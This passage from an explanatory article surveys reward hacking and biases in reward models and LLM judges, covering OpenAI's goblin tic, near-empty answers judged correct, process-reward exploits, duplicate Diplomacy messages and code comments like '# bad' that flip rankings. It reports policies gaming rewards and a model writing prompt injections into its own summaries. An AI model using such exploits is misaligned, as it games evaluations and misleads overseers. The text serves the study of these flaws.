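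A few months later, employees and users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as high as elsewhere. A trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly, so the company suspected that the training for this personality was the cause.

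The investigators next compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the outputs containing either word. The investigators already suspected personality training by this stage, but the comparison required only the two words and a record of the rewards.

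This is weaker evidence than a test with counterfactual pairs would give. An output that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing the goblin with an equally playful image would separate the effect of the goblin from the effect of playfulness. The percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the differences were. OpenAI also calls the source only a "reward signal", which may not have been a reward model trained on human comparisons.

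The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's outputs become examples for later fine-tuning and strengthen the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

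OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the stopgap, an instruction not to mention goblins or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Retiring the personality had reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 by removing the prompt that brought them out, but it did not change what the model had learned. OpenAI does not report retraining the same model without the reward, which would test the cause directly.

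### Near-empty answers that judges marked correct

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an exploit that ruined a training run. The researchers were training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions with known answers. The reward came from a larger general language model, Qwen2.5-72B, rather than from a network trained to give scores. This judge read the question, the reference answer and the smaller model's response, and replied YES or NO.

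During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the policy's divergence from the starting model rose sharply. Given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty answers correct. The collapse revealed the flaw without anyone having to guess it beforehand. The policy probably learned to do this easily because many ordinary solutions open with such phrases, so it only had to stop early.

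Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often the judges accepted them, on average and for the worst combination of response and question set.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
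| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to grade answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with the repair data added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The larger Qwen model was much worse than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, which supports the explanation. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also cause errors there.

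Once the training run had supplied a few examples, others were easy to find. The researchers searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to those examples. One match, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on half of the school mathematics questions. But the search found mostly rewordings, and it would not have found a different kind of exploit.

To repair the flaw, Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. They added these to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and fine-tuned a judge on them all. Fine-tuning on the ordinary answers alone cut the average error rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the new examples cut it to 0.1% (last two rows of the table). The new examples made the most difference in the worst case. The repaired judge agreed with people about as well as the one trained without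 them, so it had not simply become stricter. These tests covered only exploits that the researchers already knew about.

### Different reward models, different exploits

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a policy can learn where it went wrong. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions, then trained policies against it. They also recorded whether the final answers were correct, even in runs where correctness did not affect the reward. They could see reward hacking when the process reward rose while correctness fell sharply.

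A failure of this kind may not be the reward model's fault. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Suppose a response has three steps of preliminary thinking that score 0.9 each, followed by a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. The first step gets a credit of 2.2 and the calculation gets −0.5, so the policy learns to think more and calculate less, although all four scores were reasonable. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest of those scores, which gives every step in this example −0.5. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25, but with the lowest score the policy did not hack the reward until about step 270.

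Another failure, in which the policy put everything into one very long step, came from a part of the training algorithm that penalised responses with more steps. Only the last of the three types of failure was clearly an error in the reward model, which gave a high reward when the policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The reward model processes a response from beginning to end, so it scores a harmless opening without information about whether a solution will follow.

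An exploit can also take over within a few training steps. In a run by Cheng and colleagues that combined process rewards with an automatic check of the final answer, long, repetitive responses that passed the check first appeared at step 361, and training collapsed at step 365. They tried withholding the reward from repetitive responses, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that their measure of repetition missed.

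*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compares two process reward models trained with the same method, from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on the same solutions. One learned from human labels for the steps, and the other only from a language model's estimates of where the first error in each solution was likely to be. When used to choose the best of eight answers to mathematics problems, the two had average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%, but they behaved very differently in reinforcement learning.

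| Policy | Reward model with human labels | Reward model without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near-empty answers from about iteration 30 | One correct step and then nothing, from about iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Near-empty answers, mostly within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Near-empty answers after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |

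In one example of the single-step exploit, the policy had to solve |2n − 7| = 3. It stated the two cases, 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and stopped. The reward model scored this response 0.99. Someone skimming the training outputs would notice a blank response, but could mistake this one for the start of a good answer because every word is correct.

The right-hand column also shows why a run with no visible exploit is weak evidence that a reward model is sound, because one policy learned an exploit that two others trained against the same reward model did not. Longer runs can also reveal more exploits. In some runs against the reward model with human labels, the policy later switched from near-empty answers to continuing the instructions in the prompt.

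The two studies got different results from a simple safeguard, rewarding correct final answers on 10% of the problems. It kept training stable in Cheng and colleagues' main experiment. When Gadetsky and colleagues used it with their human-labelled reward model, all three policies still hacked the reward model, and one did so sooner than without the safeguard.

To find out why the exploits differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the ordinary supervised method, but on labels produced by the reward model that had learned without human labels. The near-empty answers disappeared, and the policy instead wrote the whole solution as a single long step. The researchers conclude that the kind of hacking depends mainly on the labels. That conclusion rests on one additional reward model. They also class the long step with stopping after one step, but in their published example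 the long step is a complete and correct solution. Writing it that way defeats the purpose of scoring each step but does a user little harm.

### Searching a training run for changes

In these cases, people noticed a symptom and then looked for its cause. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead searched a training run for any behaviour that had changed. Their policy, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, was learning Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game that depends on negotiation. Their hand-written reward gave one point for each supply centre gained (a territory that counts towards winning) and subtracted one for each lost. Smaller terms included 0.02 points for each message sent during the movement phases. Because the study used no reward model, it is evidence about the search method, not about flaws in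 reward models.

The researchers ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and an existing sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 latents, so they did not need the policy's own activations. They measured how each latent's activity changed during training. A language model then described the latents that changed most, discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped those that seemed to capture the same behaviour. One group suggested that the policy increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon. This method looks for changes over time, whereas clustering scored responses shows which kinds of response go together. For comparison, other language models summarised the transcripts in stages and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

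To test the hypotheses, Yan and colleagues showed language-model judges two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. A hypothesis passed if it made the judges' guesses significantly more accurate. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment also rated whether hypotheses were worth exploring.

| Source of the hypotheses | Passed the test | Rated helpful by developers |
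|---|---|---|
| Grouped latents | 90% (26 of 29) | 85% |
| Single latents | 45% (9 of 20) | 63% |
| Summaries by language models | 21% (3 of 14) | 90% |

The developers liked the summaries best, although these did worst in the test. But the test favoured latents, because the researchers chose one excerpt in each pair for showing the behaviour in question. A judge told that royal titles increase during training could pick the excerpt with royal titles, whether or not they had become more common. Yan and colleagues found similar average gains with random excerpts for single latents and summaries, but give no such figure for grouped latents. It is also unclear how they counted passes for the other two sources, because none of the examples they list for those sources was significant at the 5% level.

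In a second study, 32 volunteers made the same kind of guess about 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as chance. Eight hypotheses made them more accurate (seven of the 12 from grouped latents and one of the six from summaries), and the other ten made them less accurate. The result for each hypothesis is very uncertain because it is based on only about 15 responses, and some excerpts did not contain the behaviour. Still, a hypothesis that sounds useful to an expert may not help people recognise the behaviour.

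The search led to one case of reward hacking. A latent showed that the policy was sending more and more duplicate messages. Fifty messages earned as much reward as capturing a supply centre, so a careful reader of the reward formula might have predicted this. While investigating, the researchers noticed that the policy had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

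Yan and colleagues interpret the diary entries as reward hacking that spread to a similar action, much as the goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. Training may instead have made the policy more repetitive in general. Repeating the run without the message bonus would help decide between these explanations.

The method may also reveal problems earlier than the reward does. In a second run that failed to improve, a latent linked to ending a game phase correctly began to differ from the successful run at batch 6, but the rewards did not diverge until batch 9. The researchers found this by comparing two finished runs and have not tested the method as an alarm during training.

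### Flaws without an obvious symptom

Blank answers, repeated messages and unexpected goblins are easy to recognise once someone looks. A preference for invented quotations or overconfident claims might never cause a collapse or a complaint, because the responses look normal and some users may like them. The known cases therefore overrepresent flaws with visible effects. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a policy through a judge's scores. Reading the policy's responses may not be enough to notice such a trait.

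Faster reporting could let people outside the company learn of flaws sooner. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 for publishing reports of misbehaviour soon after observing it, even before explaining or fixing it. One of the first reports covered 27 cases during training in which an unreleased model wrote itself what amounted to prompt injections (text that manipulates a model's instructions) while summarising its work for later use. The goblin account, by comparison, appeared more than five months after the first word count.

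A report of strange behaviour doesn't identify the reward that caused it, though. Identifying the reward behind the goblins required access to the training outputs and their scores, which outsiders don't have. A developer could look for such rewards without waiting for complaints. Whenever a feature became more common during training, the developer could check which reward signals scored responses with that feature higher than other responses to the same prompt, then test the strongest candidates with counterfactual pairs.

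## Which of the reported flaws were new

A flaw can be real and harmful without being new. A rediscovery is a flaw that earlier work had reported. A new instance is a previously unreported example of a kind of flaw already known in reward models or in language models used as judges. A new kind of flaw does not closely resemble any flaw in earlier work.

### Redundant spaces and missing punctuation

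Triple spacing was the strangest preference that the evolutionary search found, but other researchers had tested a similar change almost a year earlier. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs of responses from RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, then checked whether seven reward models and three language models trained as judges still ranked the pairs correctly. One alteration, which put a space on either side of every punctuation mark, lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points in all ten models.

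That small drop is weak evidence about whether the models favour extra spaces, because Wu and colleagues altered both responses in each pair. If extra spaces add a point to any response, a pair that scored 3 and 1 now scores 4 and 2, and the ranking stays the same. This design was reasonable because some of their alterations, such as wrapping a response in quotation marks, arguably make the style worse, so a lower score would be fair. They also noticed that scores often changed a lot when rankings hardly changed. Adding the spaces to only one response in each pair would have tested whether the models favour them. *reWordBench* is therefore a precedent for suspecting that spacing matters, but it did not find that a reward model favours extra spaces.

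Bukharin and colleagues found that the attacks that fooled Nemotron-340B lacked punctuation. None of the 28 alterations removes punctuation, and the nearest earlier evidence suggests the opposite effect. In 2024, Riggs and Brinkmann noticed that punctuation raised the reward in an older model.

Missing punctuation and triple spacing are both typographical faults that accompany higher scores. They are the best candidate for a new kind of flaw, because earlier researchers had treated such faults as noise that should lower a score or leave it unchanged. The report of missing punctuation came first, but the evidence for triple spacing is much better.

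### Repeated prompts and gibberish

Bukharin and colleagues also found that a Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. This is a new and extreme instance of a known kind of flaw. Eisenstein and colleagues had seen a milder form in 2023, when policies trained to summarise began to copy longer passages from the source. Shinoda and colleagues later tested for "overlap bias", which they measure as the share of a response's tokens that also occur in the prompt, so a response that repeats the prompt word for word scores 100%. They trace the idea to a 2019 study of language-understanding models that used shared words as a shortcut.

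The flaw is probably narrower than a general bias toward copying. Shinoda and colleagues tested reward models on pairs where the better response had more overlap than the worse one, and on pairs where it had less. One model was right on 79.5% of the first group and 82.5% of the second, and another on 92.2% and 89.9%, so the models did not consistently favor overlap.

*reWordBench* provides a further clue. One of its alterations placed the better response inside the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, so that this response now repeated part of the prompt. A reward model that liked copying should have become more accurate, but all ten models became less accurate. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model fell from 79% to 64%. (The instruction to ignore the text may also have lowered the score.)

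High scores for gibberish have a clearer precedent. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring token strings in 2024, before Bukharin and colleagues made what they believed was the first automatic attack on reward models, one that didn't rely on human knowledge of the subject. Zhang and colleagues claim more narrowly that, before TOMPA, attacks trained by reinforcement learning could only produce readable text. Their result showed a known kind of flaw, but the size of the error was new.

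### Invented details

The abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues is inconsistent about whether hallucination was a new flaw. It lists hallucinations among the features past work had shown reward models to favour, then gives hallucinated content as an example of a novel bias.

Wang and colleagues rediscovered a known problem and added a useful new measurement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which they cite, showed that training can make answers more convincing to people without making them more accurate. That paper studied trained policies and the people who judged them. Wang and colleagues measured the preference for such answers directly in a reward model, and they suggest that preferences like this may be one cause of the earlier result. The unsourced quotation from a named official is a new description of the same problem.

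### The six RewardExplainer mechanisms

He and colleagues illustrate all six biases with one question about how accurate a model will be after an update. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

Three of the six flaws were already known. Padding is length bias. Polished language ("You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%") is close to the preference for jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues had measured. Decisive wording ("You should expect…") is a form of overconfidence.

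The other three flaws are new instances of known types. Rewarding responses for repeating the user's details resembles overlap bias, and rewarding them for going beyond the question resembles a bias towards vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues define partly as covering many aspects superficially. The preference for precise ranges of uncertainty is the least familiar, because earlier tests found that reward models penalise doubt. However, the example states "roughly 80–90% confidence", which a reward model might treat as high confidence.

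Several of the six flaws may be the same bias. The plain answer has six words, while the rewritten answers for padding, repeated details, extra scope and uncertainty have between 18 and 24. A preference for longer answers could account for all four, and the examples do not include a neutral addition of the same length to test this.

RewardExplainer's training data also contained examples of some of these biases, including pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues had built, so the list is weak evidence that RewardExplainer can find unknown flaws.

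### Creature words and near-empty answers

Nobody appears to have predicted that a reward for a nerdy personality would favour mentions of goblins. But Christian and colleagues showed in 2025 that reward models can give surprisingly high scores to particular words, such as "sonder", so this is a new example of a known kind of flaw. The literature on words that chatbots overuse may contain closer precedents.

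Near-empty answers are also a new instance of a known weakness. Zhao et al. and Cheng et al. both reported them in 2025, but Wu et al. cite a 2024 paper by Raina, Liusie and Gales on universal attacks against language-model judges, in which one piece of text works on many inputs.

### The finds and the five questions

The table also includes answer order and model style, two biases that Fein and colleagues reported as new after testing for them deliberately.

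| Find | Is the effect causal? | Do people dislike it? | Does it hold across prompts? | Was it unreported before? | Would a policy learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant spaces | Yes, with three rewriters | Not tested on people; a judge chose it in 2% of pairs | No: reward rose on 11 topics and fell on 7 | Yes, a new kind | Not tested |
| Invented details | Probably | Not tested on people; a judge chose it in 16% of pairs | Not tested beyond made-up events | No, a rediscovery | Not tested with this reward model; earlier training had a similar result |
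| Missing punctuation | Not tested | People rated 79% of the attacks worse, but nobody tested the feature alone | Not tested | Yes, a new kind | Not tested |
| Repeated prompts | Not tested | People rated all the attacks worse, but nobody tested the feature alone | Not tested | Partly, a new instance | Not tested |
| Gibberish (TOMPA) | Not tested for any one feature | Not tested, but hardly in doubt | Yes, on all 800 test prompts | Partly, a new instance | Not tested; very unlikely in ordinary training |
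| Six RewardExplainer mechanisms | Weak evidence from edits to single pairs | Not tested for the features alone | Not tested | Three rediscoveries, three new instances | Not tested |
| Creature words | Not tested | Not tested | Mostly: higher scores in 76.2% of datasets | Partly, a new instance | Yes |
| Near-empty answers | Yes | Not tested, but hardly in doubt | Yes, though rates varied greatly between judges | Partly, a new instance | Yes |
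| Answer order | Yes | Not tested, but it lowers accuracy | Partly: large for school mathematics, small or absent elsewhere | Partly, a new instance | Not tested |
| Model style | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested by topic | Partly, a new instance | Not tested |

Policies are known to have learned to exploit only two of the reported flaws, the two that people noticed in a policy's writing. The typographical flaws are the most likely to be new, but there is no evidence that a policy would learn to exploit them in ordinary training.

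### Audits that began with a hypothesis

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features before they tested anything: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each. The questions for the first three came from users of a chatbot comparison site. For sycophancy they generated questions that state an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness they used research questions about language technology, because a vague answer to those is clearly worse.

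Models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models went against the human majority on more than half the pairs. Across all five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Fine-tuning on pairs in which the biased version loses reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

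Most of these biases were already well known, and Bharadwaj and colleagues cite earlier reports for length, lists and sycophancy. They cite no earlier reports where they introduce jargon and vagueness, the two features with the most disagreement. If those two were new in 2025, researchers found them just by thinking about how language models write.

Fein and colleagues also started with guesses. Other researchers had shown that language models choosing from a list tend to favour certain positions, but nobody had studied this in reward models. Fein's team tested for it by moving the correct option to each of the four positions in multiple-choice questions and measuring how often the reward model scored the correct answer highest.

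For an older reward model, accuracy varied between positions with a standard deviation of 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For Skywork-V2-8B, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 7.6 points. The researchers then listed the options in an ordinary sentence. On school mathematics, Skywork-V2-8B was 24.3 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last. On the other three datasets, the gap was zero to about three points.

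The prompt sets the order of the options, so a policy cannot change it. A policy could still exploit the bias by choosing the first option whenever it is unsure, but Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test this.

Their other new bias is a sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. To measure it, they calculated how predictable a response is to a language model m, compared with how predictable it is to others:

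Δs = s_m − median of s over the other models

Here s is the log-probability of the response divided by its length in bytes. If s is −0.50 for a Llama model and the median for the other models is −0.60, then Δs is +0.10, and the response is more typical of that Llama model than of the rest.

They calculated Δs for ten language models on 4,800 responses and compared it with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with Δs for some of the language models. Squaring these figures suggests that roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings is associated with style on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

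This evidence is weaker than the evidence for answer order. A language model with a recognisable style may also write better answers, and the researchers did not rewrite the same content in different styles. They also cite a close precedent by Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's family slightly higher.

### Has open-ended search found more than careful guessing?

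Searches for unknown flaws in reward models have not yet clearly found any. Of the ten biases that Wang and colleagues confirmed, four are close to ones that people had already named. One is the unsourced quotation, which is an invented detail. Another is putting technical terms in brackets, which is a form of jargon. The other two, praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance and encouraging them to gather evidence, resemble sycophancy.

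Of the ten flaws, only triple spacing looks like a new kind. The remaining five are new descriptions that are harder to classify. Two are the model's doubtful claims that it is objective and that it learns continuously. The other three add advice, often to a bare refusal: the suggestion to see a professional, the checklist for reporting bad behaviour and the mistakes that get people caught. These three might reflect a preference for fuller answers.

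Guessing has also exposed some large errors. Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of correct computer code and "# good" to every line of incorrect code, which doesn't change what the code does. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked 93% of the pairs correctly without the comments, but only 22% with them. When both responses had "# bad" on every line, its accuracy returned to 93%. Eight of the ten models tested ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly with the contrasting comments. A policy could easily write such comments in its own code, but the study did not test whether one would learn to.

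They found another flaw by reading the benchmark carefully. In its mathematics questions, every correct response puts the final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When they swapped the two formats, the same Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73%.

The comparison is not entirely fair to open-ended search. Researchers have been guessing at biases for years and may not publish the guesses that fail, while automated searches are recent and have covered only a few reward models. Researchers can also rerun a search on a new reward model without first thinking of biases to test. The clearest advantage of open-ended search so far is finding features, such as triple spacing, that people would be unlikely to think of testing.

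Developers may be able to reduce some flaws without naming them at all. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase, by minimising

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α sets the strength of the second term. On difficult chat questions, the 28 alterations lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 16.6 points on average, but lowered this one's by only 8.7. Most of the alterations were nothing like paraphrases. There was a cost, as accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The ranking test also cannot show whether this training would remove a preference like the one for triple spaces.

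### What a proposing model has already read

A language model that proposes biases was probably trained on papers about length bias, sycophancy and other known biases. Even if the prompt doesn't mention reward models, that training may make the model more likely to flag a flattering sentence, because so many papers discuss flattery.

This affects how much credit the search deserves, but not whether a confirmed bias is real, since that is established by the reward model's scores. It may also affect what the search misses, because a model that has learned which features researchers worry about may be less likely to consider others.

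Triple spacing is the best evidence that a search can go beyond this knowledge, because the search found it by mutation. A more direct test would be to run the search with a language model whose training data end before anyone reported a particular bias, and see whether it still finds that bias. People also draw on existing knowledge. Fein and colleagues, for example, took the idea of answer order from published work on language models.

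### When a specific description is really new

Whether a reported flaw counts as new depends on how broadly it is described. Almost any flaw is new if the description is narrow enough, but nearly every bias is also an instance of favouring appearance over substance, which is already a familiar problem.

For practical purposes, a flaw is new if the published checks for the known bias it resembles would have missed it. An ordinary test for length bias would catch padding, but none of the published tests discussed here would have caught triple spacing, including the one that added spaces to both responses.

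A narrow description of a bias can be useful even when the bias is familiar. For example, Wang and colleagues found a preference for lists only in how-to answers, and a developer who tested only a broad mixture of prompts would miss it.

Another test is to remove the known bias and see whether the specific preference remains. If a reward model no longer favours longer answers but still scores an answer higher for repeating the user's details, the two preferences are probably separate. He and colleagues retrained each reward model once to correct all the biases they had found in it, so their results don't establish whether correcting the preference for padding alone would have removed some of the others. A preference that appears after the repair may also be one that the repair created, like the overconfidence that followed Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.
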